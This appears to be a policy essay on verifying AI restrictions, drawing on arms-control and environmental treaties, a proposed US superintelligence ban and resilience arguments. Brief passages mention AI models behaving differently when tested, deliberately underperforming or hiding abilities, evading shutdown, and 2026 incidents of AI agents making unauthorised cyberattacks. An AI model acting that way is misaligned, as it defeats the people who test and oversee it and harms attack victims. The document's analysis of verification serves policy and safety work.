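Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the agreement saves by avoiding an arms race or war, G is what the cheater gains from new weapons, and k is the cost of the attempt.

Suppose S is 10, G is 60, k is 1 and an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success. The right-hand side is 5 and the left-hand side is 1 + 9τ, so monitoring must detect at least 44 per cent of attempts. If the chance of success rises to 15 per cent, monitoring must detect at least 76 per cent. If inspections intrusive enough to detect more than 60 per cent of attempts would also expose the inspected state to attack, an agreement is possible when the chance of success is 10 per cent but not when it is 15 per cent.

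The model implies that if inspections exposed nothing useful to a rival, some level of imperfect monitoring would always make an agreement possible. This is a strong argument for instruments that reveal only whether a state is complying, as privacy-preserving checks on AI chips are meant to do.

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s fit the theory well. Battleships took years to build and were too large to hide, so governments could limit them without inspections. They could not do the same for aircraft, because civilian factories could quickly switch to military production. Inspectors could have checked the factories, but Britain feared that inspections would reveal how low its military supplies were.

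Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office in charge of his security. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam feared the inspections would help the United States overthrow him. His fear was reasonable, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. A more accurate detector would have solved this problem only if inspectors could have used it without exposing Saddam's security arrangements.

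### How the INF Treaty opened a missile factory

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles. Satellites could not verify the elimination, because the missiles were small and travelled on mobile launchers. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their most sensitive factories either.

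Soviet policy on inspections changed after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. Political leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that admitting inspectors would barely change the balance of power. At one point, Soviet negotiators offered to let inspectors inside missile factories when the United States was asking only for inspectors at the gates.

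The final treaty allowed each side to monitor one production site permanently. Workers at the Soviet site made the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage was identical to that of the banned SS-20. American engineers devised an X-ray scanner that measured the second stage inside its closed container, which identified the missile without revealing much else about its design. Soviet officials later complained that some images covered several centimetres more than the agreement allowed.

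Coe and Vaynman present the treaty as a case where the trade-off became less severe. The scanner helped, but the political change mattered more, because American laboratories could probably have built a similar device earlier if the Soviet Union had been willing to let anyone install it. In a 2026 book, Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role, arguing that uncertainty caused by a new leader or social unrest can make agreements with intensive verification possible.

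### Two treaties without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no verification system. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States gave up little by signing, because President Nixon had already ended its offensive programme in 1969.

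After signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments did not learn the full scale of the programme until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia admitted the violation in 1992.

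Inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention would have been difficult, since the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. Concern for secrecy also kept governments from trying. In their history of the Soviet programme, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas conclude that the United States opposed stronger monitoring in the 1990s mainly to protect its own biodefence work. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft verification protocol, arguing that the measures would miss cheaters while exposing government and commercial secrets.

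The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 has worked much better with similarly modest means of checking compliance. Member states report on their stockpiles and on the mines they destroy, and a network of campaign groups publishes its own annual assessment. The treaty provides for fact-finding missions, but members have relied mainly on these reports. Member states have destroyed more than 55 million mines. When government forces in Yemen laid mines in 2011, journalists and human rights groups publicised it, and Yemen acknowledged the violation two years later.

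Anti-personnel mines injure people in places where doctors and reporters can find the victims, and a small secret stockpile gives a country little advantage over its rivals. The United States, Russia and China wanted to keep their mines and never joined the treaty banning them. Five European neighbours of Russia gave notice of withdrawal in 2025 because they now saw mines as important for their defence. The treaty has therefore depended on its members not wanting mines very much, and governments are unlikely to feel the same way about advanced AI.

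### What follows detection

A government that discovers a violation still has to decide what to do about it. The American strategist Fred Iklé wrote in a January 1961 article that "detecting violations is not enough" (quoted in The Foreign Service Journal, 2009). He had argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960), while the Geneva negotiations were under way, that the risk of detection deters a state only if it expects the consequences to outweigh what it gains by cheating. He considered world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures to restore the earlier balance, and punishment beyond that.

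The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, says that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. There is some support for this. American satellites discovered an illegal Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in 1983, but the Soviet Union did not admit the violation until 1989. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty, but it withdrew only in 2019, by which time Russia had deployed the banned missile. However, American pressure did eventually lead the Soviet Union to agree to dismantle the radar.

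Delays like these would matter far more for AI. A battleship took years to build, which gave rival countries time to respond, but a large hidden data centre could complete a forbidden training run in about a month. The violator could then copy the model to other sites. Iklé's remedy of restoring the earlier balance would also defeat the agreement's purpose if the injured country did so by training a forbidden model. An AI agreement therefore needs a response that governments have settled in advance and can carry out within weeks, such as cutting the power to the violator's declared data centres.

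### Whether technology or politics came first

| Agreement | Means of checking at signature | Part played by technology |
|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties, 1922 and 1930 | Spies and newspapers | Existing means were sufficient |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Fallout sampling and other remote sensors | Precondition that shaped the rule |
| SALT I, 1972 | Satellites | Precondition that shaped the rule |
| Threshold test ban, 1974 | Distant seismic stations, with disputed yields | Improved after signature |
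| INF Treaty, 1987 | Satellites, inspectors and a planned scanner | Developed as politics changed |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | Seismic stations good enough since the late 1960s | Available long before agreement |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | None beyond intelligence | Absent, and a major party cheated |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | National reports and campaign groups | Hardly needed |

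Arms control treaties have not always depended on having the technology to verify them first. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention and the Mine Ban Treaty without it, and they signed the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty before they could agree on how to measure a violation. But when rival powers limited something they both valued, and the limit lasted, each could detect large violations. The 1974 treaty fits this pattern because distant stations could detect any explosion near 150 kilotons, even though analysts disagreed about its exact size.

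Eight agreements are too few to prove the narrower claim. Governments may also choose to negotiate about the weapons they can already monitor, in which case treaties and monitoring instruments would be found together even if no government signed because of the instruments.

Different AI rules resemble different arms control treaties. A limit on very large data centres resembles the naval treaties, because the buildings are hard to hide and slow to build. A pause that allows inference but not training is closer to the INF Treaty, because inspectors need a special instrument to tell permitted work from forbidden work. A ban on small research experiments is closest to the Biological Weapons Convention.

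Mauricio Baker, who later led the RAND paper on six layers of verification, drew similar lessons in a 2023 study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. He concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying rules on large-scale AI training would be no worse than those governments had managed in nuclear arms control. He recommended developing secure, affordable methods that protect secrets, and setting up a partial verification system that governments could quickly extend once they had the political will.

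The test ban supports this advice. The seismologists who began designing a global network in 1976 had done much of the work by the time negotiations on a full ban resumed in 1994. But they had learned to identify explosions largely by recording the hundreds of underground tests that the 1963 treaty allowed. AI inspectors would likewise need practice on real data centres. Governments could provide it through joint trials like those of 1988, before they agree on what to prohibit.

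## Environmental treaties and the means of checking them

Arms control negotiators worried that inspections would expose military secrets. Governments that limit pollution usually have less to hide, so their treaties show more clearly what measurement can contribute. In Europe, measurements showed that acid rain crossed borders and helped persuade governments to act. Under the treaty that protects the ozone layer, measurements exposed a breach that official reports had missed. Governments had more success with oil pollution from ships when they added a rule that inspectors could check by looking at the ship.

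### Reports, trade and money under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out substances that destroy the ozone layer. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. The treaty ended legal CFC production for most uses worldwide by 2010. Its routine operation involves few scientific instruments.

Each member reports every year how much of each substance it produced, imported and exported. Members may not trade in these substances with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. The Multilateral Fund, to which richer members contribute, helps developing countries pay for the switch to alternatives. In 1999, it agreed to give China $150 million to close its CFC factories.

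If a member misses a target, a committee of ten countries investigates why. It can recommend help, a warning or the suspension of treaty rights, and it usually starts with help. Russia said in 1995 that it could not meet the 1996 deadline. It then accepted a timetable and foreign money, and stopped producing CFCs in 2000.

*Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* lists common explanations for the Montreal Protocol's success, including the manageable number of sources, profitable substitutes, financial aid and the members' willingness to revise the rules. None of these is a means of detection. But a government can report only the production it knows about and is willing to admit. Scientists provide an independent check by measuring the air at remote sites, which they began doing regularly in the 1970s, before the treaty existed.

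### How air samples revealed unreported production

CFC-11, used mainly in foam, supplies a quarter of the chlorine that reaches the stratosphere. Scientists can estimate how much of it the world emits without visiting a single factory, because they know roughly how fast sunlight destroys it:

emissions = amount destroyed in a year − fall in the total amount in the air

The gas lasts about 57.5 years on average. In 2016 the atmosphere held about 230 parts per trillion, or roughly 5.3 million tonnes, so about 92,000 tonnes should have broken down in a year. But the concentration was falling by only 1 part per trillion a year, or about 23,000 tonnes. New emissions of around 69,000 tonnes must have made up the difference.

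Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, used a fuller version of this calculation and found that emissions averaged 54,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year from 2002 to 2012 and 67,000 ± 3,000 from 2014 to 2016. This was an increase of 25 ± 13 per cent (13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year), even though countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

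Two other observations pointed to a new source in the Northern Hemisphere. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres grew by 50 per cent after 2012. From 2013, autumn air samples at Mauna Loa in Hawaii that were rich in CFC-11 also tended to contain more of the industrial gases that eastern Asia emits, a correlation that had been weaker before.

The estimate had a large uncertainty. Air circulation in the stratosphere had changed, and Montzka and colleagues calculated that this might account for up to half of the apparent increase. Old foam also leaks CFC-11 for decades without any new production, but to explain the measurements, the share leaking each year would have had to double in 15 years, which they considered improbable. They concluded that someone was making the gas in breach of the treaty.

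### Finding the source

Less than eight weeks later, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, published the results of its own inquiry in *Blowing It* (2018). The report presents evidence from 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces that they used CFC-11 to make foam. EIA had contacted only 21 companies, according to McLaughlin (2018). Laboratory tests later found the gas in foam samples from companies EIA had investigated.

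The interviews also showed why ordinary inspections had failed. The China Project's *Reports confirm ozone-killing substance in Chinese factories* (2018) describes factories that labelled their stocks as another substance. One owner said contacts among local officials could warn him to shut down before a police check. Another hid barrels inside a container of boards that customs officers would not bother to open.

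Air measurements then narrowed down the location. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) combined frequent readings from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan with weather models that trace how pollution travels. It estimated that eastern mainland China emitted 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. That was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. Nobody could locate the rest, partly because the monitoring networks covered many regions poorly (The Conversation, 2019).

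The case was convincing because the air data and the interviews agreed, although the air data could not show which industry was responsible and the interviews could not show how much gas the whole country emitted.

China's environment ministry disputed the 2019 findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?* Global CFC-11 emissions were already falling, and *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) found a drop of 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes in one year.

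| Area | Emissions before the rise (2008–2012) | During the rise | In 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 56,000 tonnes a year | 69,000 (2014–2018) | 52,000 |
| Eastern mainland China | 7,200 | About 15,000 (2014–2017) | 5,000 |

Each global figure is uncertain by about 10,000 tonnes, but much of that comes from uncertainty about how long the gas lasts, which affects every year's figure in the same way. The change between years is therefore more certain than the totals.

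The reason production ended is less clear. Montzka and colleagues credit tougher enforcement in China and elsewhere after 2017, yet Chinese inspectors had found little illegal production compared with what the air measurements implied. Emissions of two related chemicals from eastern China fell a year or two before those of CFC-11, which suggests some factories stopped before the inspections of late 2018. Scientists could confirm from the air measurements that the breach had mostly ended, even though nobody had a full list of the factories.

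### What the atmospheric check could miss

Foam trapped most of the illegal gas, so it never reached the instruments. Montzka and colleagues estimate that unreported production was 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year between 2013 and 2018, and that 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes remained in foam and other products by 2020. If a factory makes 10,000 tonnes a year and 30 per cent escapes during production and foam-blowing, only 3,000 tonnes reach the air at first, well within the uncertainty of the 2018 estimate. A nearby station might detect the increase, but the global network could easily miss it.

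Coverage has since improved in at least one region. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* describes two sites in Zhejiang province that are more sensitive than Gosan to emissions from several eastern provinces. But emissions of another controlled gas unexpectedly began rising again in 2017, according to *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*.

The check was also slow. Emissions rose from about 2013, but the proof was not published until May 2018. The ozone layer could tolerate that delay. Montzka and colleagues expect the illegal gas to add less than 2.5 per cent to the chlorine from other sources, if production does not resume.

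### A rule that port inspectors could check

After a delivery, tanker crews used to fill some of the empty cargo tanks with seawater for ballast and wash out the others. The water mixed with the oil left on the tank walls, and the crews pumped the mixture overboard before reaching port. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, puts the loss at about 0.4 per cent of the cargo, or 400 tons per voyage for an average tanker.

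The main international convention on pollution from ships, MARPOL, limits oil discharges from tankers in three ways. Within 50 miles of a coast, the discharge may leave no visible oil. Farther out, a tanker may release up to 60 litres of oil per mile. Over the whole voyage, it may release no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity. A ship that carries 100,000 tons may therefore release less than 7 tons instead of 400, so full compliance would nearly have solved the problem.

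Compliance was hard to check. Patrol aircraft and naval vessels had to find a ship while its oil was still on the water. If the ship had broken the limit per mile, only the country where it was registered could prosecute. Inspectors could detect a breach of the limit for the whole voyage when the tanker came back to load, because clean tanks meant the crew had dumped the oil. But those inspectors worked for oil-exporting countries, which had little reason to delay their customers' ships.

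MARPOL also requires equipment. Segregated ballast tanks hold only seawater, so it never touches the cargo. Crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with oil instead of water. Large tankers built after 1982 need both, and older ones need at least one. An inspector in any port can check for the equipment, and the port can detain a ship that lacks it.

Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, compared how well tankers obeyed the two sets of rules. Both applied to the same countries over the same period, and both gave shipping companies strong financial reasons to cheat. Compliance with the equipment rule was "dramatically higher", and Mitchell attributed the difference to the design of the rules.

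This is surprising because the industry preferred the discharge limits. Segregated tanks added about $5 million to the price of a ship and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, with no economic benefit to the owner. Careful handling could have saved $17,000 worth of oil per voyage, though some of that money would have gone to the oil companies that owned the cargo rather than to independent shipowners.

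The equipment rule left fewer opportunities to cheat and made cheating easier to detect. A captain could break a discharge limit on every voyage, at night and far from land, and the evidence soon dispersed. An owner could omit the required tanks only when the ship was built, with the shipyard's knowledge, and the omission remained visible in every port for the rest of the ship's life. More patrol aircraft would have caught more discharges, but many prosecutions would still have been left to the countries where the ships were registered. Detaining a ship costs the owner money immediately and doesn't require a foreign court.

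The better rule still depended on political power. Most shipping countries opposed it but accepted it largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more. Mitchell (1993) describes how leadership on oil pollution passed from Britain to the United States, which cared more about the problem and had far more influence over other countries.

Equipment is also less dependable when the crew has to choose to use it. Ships carry separators to clean oily waste from their engine rooms. *It's Time to End the MARPOL Merry-go-round* (Maitland, 2015) reports a steady stream of cases in which inspectors found falsified records and often a "magic pipe" that bypasses the separator. Most successful American prosecutions rely on a whistleblower aboard. Segregated ballast tanks work better because they leave the crew with no oily ballast water to dump.

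### Shared measurements of acid rain

In 1947, European scientists set up a network of stations to measure the nutrients that reached farmland from the air. Swedish researchers later noticed that rain was becoming more acidic. *Introduction to the European Monitoring and Evaluation Programme (EMEP)* (Tørseth, 2012) recounts that these researchers suggested sulphur emissions could damage ecosystems far from their source. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy countries, coordinated a study from 1972 to 1977. Its new stations, emissions records and models showed that large amounts of pollution crossed borders.

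Governments signed a convention on the problem in 1979 and kept the stations running as a joint programme, EMEP. The convention set no limit on sulphur emissions, but a 1985 protocol required its members to cut them by 30 per cent between 1980 and 1993. Measurement therefore began well before the limits, and its first purpose was to show governments that the problem existed.

The models estimate how much of each country's sulphur lands in every other country:

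sulphur landing in a country = sum of (each country's emissions × the share that lands there)

Suppose country A emits 1 million tonnes of sulphur and 5 per cent (50,000 tonnes) lands on a neighbour's lakes, while country B emits 200,000 tonnes and 20 per cent (40,000 tonnes) lands there. Cutting B's emissions by 100,000 tonnes would keep 20,000 tonnes out of the lakes, four times as much as the same cut in A. The 1985 protocol set the same percentage cut for every country, regardless of such differences. A second protocol, signed in 1994, took them into account and set a separate ceiling for each country, based on how much sulphur the affected soils and lakes could absorb without damage.

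These calculations were useful in negotiations because no single government controlled them. EMEP analysed the members' measurements centrally and had modelling centres in both Oslo and Moscow during the Cold War. This made it harder for a minister to dismiss an unwelcome result as a rival's propaganda.

Countries that shared the same data still had different interests. Britain, Poland and the United States stayed out of the 1985 protocol. West Germany had strongly opposed international action until 1982, when it began urging all countries to tackle air pollution at its source, according to AirClim's *Looking back over 40 years*. By then many Germans feared for their own forests. EMEP was also more useful for guiding negotiations than for checking compliance. Countries reported their own emissions, and each station measured a mixture of pollution from many countries, so a small false claim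 would have been difficult to trace.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and fails

The CFC-11 discovery was possible because the gas lasts for decades and spreads through the whole atmosphere, so emissions from a factory in Shandong eventually change readings in Hawaii. An AI training run, by contrast, leaves traces such as heat and power use mainly at its own site, where a government can disguise them. If the developer never releases the model, outsiders may not see its effects either.

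Comparing the number of chips manufactured with the number registered is the closest equivalent to the atmospheric calculation. Both can reveal that something is missing without showing where it is. But the chip count relies on company records, which people can falsify, and it does not show what any chip has computed. Slow detection would also matter more for AI, because a forbidden training run could be over in a month, while the ozone treaty survived a breach that took five years to prove.

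Mitchell's finding is easier to apply. MIRI's proposed ban on keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites works like the tanker rule, because an inspector only has to count the chips. Permanent limits on the connections between chips are even more like segregated tanks, because they would make some violations impractical, not just illegal.

However, such rules would become less effective over time. As training becomes more efficient, 16 chips can do more each year, whereas a ballast tank keeps oil out of the water as well after 20 years as when it was new. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research into more efficient training, which inspectors could not check by looking at equipment.

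Rival governments could also copy EMEP by measuring AI capabilities together before they agree on any limit. They could start with models whose weights are public, so neither side would have to reveal secrets. The results would be harder to interpret than EMEP's rainfall data, because an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested.

An AI agreement could adopt versions of the Montreal Protocol's trade rules and payments without any new science. Its members could refuse to sell advanced chips to countries outside it, while a few companies control the supply, and could offer one another access to approved models. But a foam manufacturer that gave up CFC-11 could switch to another gas and keep selling foam, whereas a government that gave up training more advanced models would have no substitute if it believed that its security depended on having the best one.

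## Whether the choice between technical fixes and institutional change survives

Treaties on weapons and pollution have needed very different amounts of technology. The landmine treaty relies mostly on national reports, while the INF Treaty needed a purpose-built X-ray scanner. People who say that restrictions on AI depend on technical capabilities may likewise mean any of three things:

- Restrictions need some technical means, such as a count of chips or a test of what a model can do.
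- They need new technical means, which nobody has yet built or proved.
- It is therefore incoherent to prefer restricting AI to doing technical work.

Almost every rule needs some technical means, but whether it needs new ones depends on what the rule allows and how far the parties trust each other. Someone can accept both points and still coherently prefer restriction.

### Which rules need new instruments

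In September 2026, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claimed that his country had in effect already banned superintelligence without a law written for the purpose. According to *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026), he said that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build such a system, and that its copyright law makes it illegal to develop a leading language model there.

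The shortage of data centres is a real and visible limit, but it will last only until someone builds more. Copyright is a weaker barrier, because a court needs evidence of what a developer copied and where. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over an image generator, but during the 2025 trial it dropped its claim about training because it had found no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Neither obstacle prevents a British company from using a model trained abroad.

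Rules on how companies conduct experiments require technical capabilities, though many of these already exist. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, blame the summer's cyberattacks on badly designed experiments. They want policymakers to oversee the writing of scientifically based research protocols. A protocol might forbid connecting a test environment to the internet. An inspector could check compliance by examining the cables and network settings, without measuring the model's abilities. It is harder to decide which precautions would contain a particular model.

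Barnett argues that slowing or steering AI requires largely the same monitoring as halting it. A government that wants developers to use certain safety techniques has to see what they are training, and it will want to check on its rivals too. He makes an exception for governments that will accept much less assurance. They may have little use for comprehensive monitoring of training if they rely mainly on legal liability, or on what companies report under the companies' own safety frameworks.

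Steering AI development may take more technology than halting it. Inspectors can confirm that a chip has no power without knowing anything about AI. To confirm that it runs only approved models, they need ways to recognise the work it is doing. Verifying that training stays within limits is harder still. A government that wants moderate restrictions on its rivals therefore depends more on new verification tools than one that wants a complete stop.

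Liability avoids the need for much of this monitoring because courts act after the harm, but courts still have to establish which system caused it. Even with full access to its own records, OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

### What a court would have to establish under a ban

A ban seems to avoid having to judge each model on its merits. Supporters can point to Westover and Sheffield's warning that regulators cannot reliably tell which models will be dangerous. If they are right, a clear ban is safer than a system of approvals.

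This idea can be tested against the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had issued safety rules. Advanced systems would then need approval before deployment. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could inspect models before release and order companies to modify or disable them.

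The bill also covers systems with "precursor" abilities. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* lists these as evading shutdown commands, launching unauthorised cyberattacks, improving the design of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and recursive self-improvement. People who recklessly break certain provisions could spend up to 20 years in prison. A prosecutor would need different evidence to convict them under each part of the bill.

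| System | What the prosecutor would have to show | Likely evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI during the pause | Training used at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Chip records, cloud bills, testimony |
| AI with a precursor ability | It can do one of the listed things | Incident logs, capability tests |
| Superintelligence, by performance | It exceeds human performance across most domains | Tests in many fields |
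| Superintelligence, by danger | It could destroy or disempower humanity | Expert forecasts |

The pause comes closest to a clear prohibition. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it would apply to systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the head of the new department would adjust that threshold every year. A court could establish the size of a large training run without deciding whether the model was dangerous. But the pause would also forbid modifying or fine-tuning a covered system. Anyone can attempt this cheaply on a model with published weights, so prosecutors might never learn of it.

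Superintelligence is much harder to define. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. When the bill was introduced, the definition quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* covered systems that exceed human performance across most domains or are capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

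Suppose a court divides human cognition into 100 fields, and a model at least equals skilled professionals in 70 of them but surpasses them in only 40. The model would probably meet the earlier definition but fail the performance test in the later one. The result would change again if the court compared the model with average adults or with the best specialist in each field. The parties could also dispute which software the testers should use, since that can change a score considerably. Both sides would have to rely on forecasts about the ability to disempower humanity, because no experiment can demonstrate it directly without causing the disaster.

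A prosecutor has an advantage over a licensing authority, because tests can prove that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one. For example, the records of the Hugging Face attack are strong evidence that OpenAI's agents could carry out unauthorised cyberattacks. The ban might therefore cover models that already exist, depending on how courts read the list of precursors.

The recklessness standard would also help prosecutors. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously disregarding a substantial risk, and emails could show that staff had warned an executive about that risk. But prosecutors would still have to prove that the system met the law's definition, and courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to tell people what it forbids.

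Uncertainty about the boundary might deter developers before any trial. An executive who could go to prison, and whose company could lose its assets and its right to operate, has good reason to avoid building systems near the boundary. The threat of these penalties would have less effect on a developer that sincerely believes its model is nowhere near superintelligent, and almost none on a foreign military laboratory. Congress could make the ban easier to enforce by prohibiting specific steps, such as training a model with more than a stated amount of compute, instead of a level of intelligence.

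The bill was still in committee in November. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University reject the choice between restricting AI and making models safe. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that governments cannot keep powerful AI from people who would misuse it for long, because the knowledge needed to build it is widespread and the cost keeps falling. Trying would also concentrate AI in a few companies, whose failures would then affect everyone. They favor making society better able to withstand misuse and accidents.

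One example is a phishing email, which tricks the reader into giving away a password. A marketer and a thief can ask a model for the same persuasive message, so safety training offers limited protection. Email filters and secure login systems work regardless of who wrote the message or which model they used. These defences also don't require an agreement with China or inspectors in data centres.

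Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to have time to adapt, because organisations take far longer to adopt a new technology than researchers take to invent it. The 2026 incidents are a problem for this view. As MacCarthy and Beier point out, the models had not reached the public when they attacked outside companies and government websites, so slow adoption offered no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor's remedy, better security, would have helped the victims, but they had no warning that they needed it.

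Biology is a harder case. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, warned in an August 2026 report that AI may favour attackers in some fields because defenders cannot develop or deploy countermeasures in time. Its recommendations include spending on resilience in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and preparing to slow AI down. Resilience also requires measurement. A health agency has to detect an unusual outbreak and a software company has to find the flaw that an attacker used, but neither needs to know how much compute went into the attacker's model.

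### Why preferring restriction is coherent

A campaigner who accepts that an international pause cannot work without monitoring may still do more for it by campaigning than by building monitors. Suppose governments have a 5 per cent chance of agreeing to a pause, and the available tools have a 50 per cent chance of making it hold. The overall chance of success is then 2.5 per cent. Perfect tools would raise the overall chance to 5 per cent. A campaign that raised the chance of agreement to 20 per cent would raise the overall chance to 10 per cent, even with the same tools.

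If agreement were likely and the tools poor, the same arithmetic would favour engineering. The chance of agreement and the chance of having adequate tools also affect each other. Better satellites helped to make SALT I possible, and political demand for a test ban led governments to fund much of modern seismology. Someone can therefore believe that a pause needs technical tools and still think that the next year's effort should go into politics.

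The charge of incoherence also depends on treating all technical work as the same. A campaigner may oppose relying on alignment because it would let companies continue as before, and still want a power meter on every data centre. Critics of technical fixes would be inconsistent if they demanded a pause that let rival states keep running their models, insisted on near certainty that nobody was cheating, and rejected both new instruments and intrusive inspection, but few of them hold all of those views.

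### Who controls the instruments

Verification tools support political change, whereas a technical fix is supposed to make such change unnecessary. A meter on a data centre restricts nobody until a government has decided what the data centre may do. Reuel and colleagues define technical AI governance in much this way, as analysis and tools that help officials notice problems, compare policies and enforce the one they choose. They add that solving every problem they list would not solve AI governance. Engineering cannot settle, for example, how to include the countries that AI affects in international decisions about AI.

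Britain's AI Security Institute shows that technical tools are limited without legal authority. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in leading models before release, and non-profits around the world use its testing software. But no law requires companies to give the institute their models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri say its access has been under threat.

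A critic can reply, with Selbst and colleagues, that institutions come to favour whatever their instruments measure. Harms that those instruments miss are then easy to neglect. Compute thresholds, for example, do nothing about a small model that discriminates against job applicants.

Instruments for restricting AI also change who has power. Barnett recommends limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and steering those buyers towards renting from large cloud companies, so that the hardware stays in a few places that governments can track. This would also give those companies more customers and more control over who can use AI. Reuel and colleagues warn that hardware for monitoring large AI projects could also help a government spy unreasonably on people using chips for legitimate purposes.

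These are good reasons to argue over the design and ownership of the tools, but weaker reasons to do without them, because their absence also benefits someone. When outsiders cannot check a company's claims, the company decides what the public learns. Legislators can reduce the dangers by limiting what the tools record, who may see the results and how long anyone keeps them. They can also fund work on harms that compute does not measure.

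### Where checking and alignment research overlap

Reuel and colleagues distinguish technical AI governance from alignment because the former does not aim to make AI systems safer directly. They exclude safety and robustness research unless it also supports governance, as some of it does.

| Work | Use in checking a restriction | Use in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing out hidden abilities | Shows whether a model crosses a capability threshold | Shows whether training removed an ability or only hid it |
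| Reading a model's reasoning or internal workings | Helps to expose deliberate underperformance | Helps to expose deception |
| Making models resist modification | Keeps an approved model from gaining forbidden abilities | Keeps safeguards in place |
| Chip registers, location checks and power meters | Locate chips and indicate what they are doing | None directly |

Some restrictions depend more than others on technical work that alignment also needs. An inspector can enforce a limit on the number of chips in a building without any progress in alignment. Enforcing a rule about dangerous abilities requires testers who can tell when a model is hiding them, which is also a problem for alignment researchers. Automated inspection depends on alignment too, because a government that uses an AI model to search a company's code for forbidden training has to trust that model to report what it finds.

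People who say restriction is no way to avoid technical problems are partly right. Anyone who doubts that researchers will ever understand AI models well enough to align them should also doubt licences that depend on similar understanding. They have good reason to prefer limits on chips and compute, even though these are crude.

### What follows if verification is not ready

Barnett says methods for monitoring chips have to get beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by states. Readers can draw very different conclusions from this.

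One is that governments should build the tools now. Six of the Institute for Progress's 23 recommendations concern verification:

- CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, should help lead a consortium with industry to build and deploy prototypes.
- The consortium should set up hardware testbeds for government, industry and non-profits.
- It should offer prizes, with money from philanthropists.
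- It should coordinate the construction of a data centre whose work outsiders can fully verify.
- Two federal research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, should start their own programmes.
- Intelligence agencies should develop ways to monitor computing without the other side's help.

The verifiable data centre would fill one of the largest gaps in the evidence, since most tests so far have used single chips or simulations. The institute also wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year for all its work, not much more than the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimate for one training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

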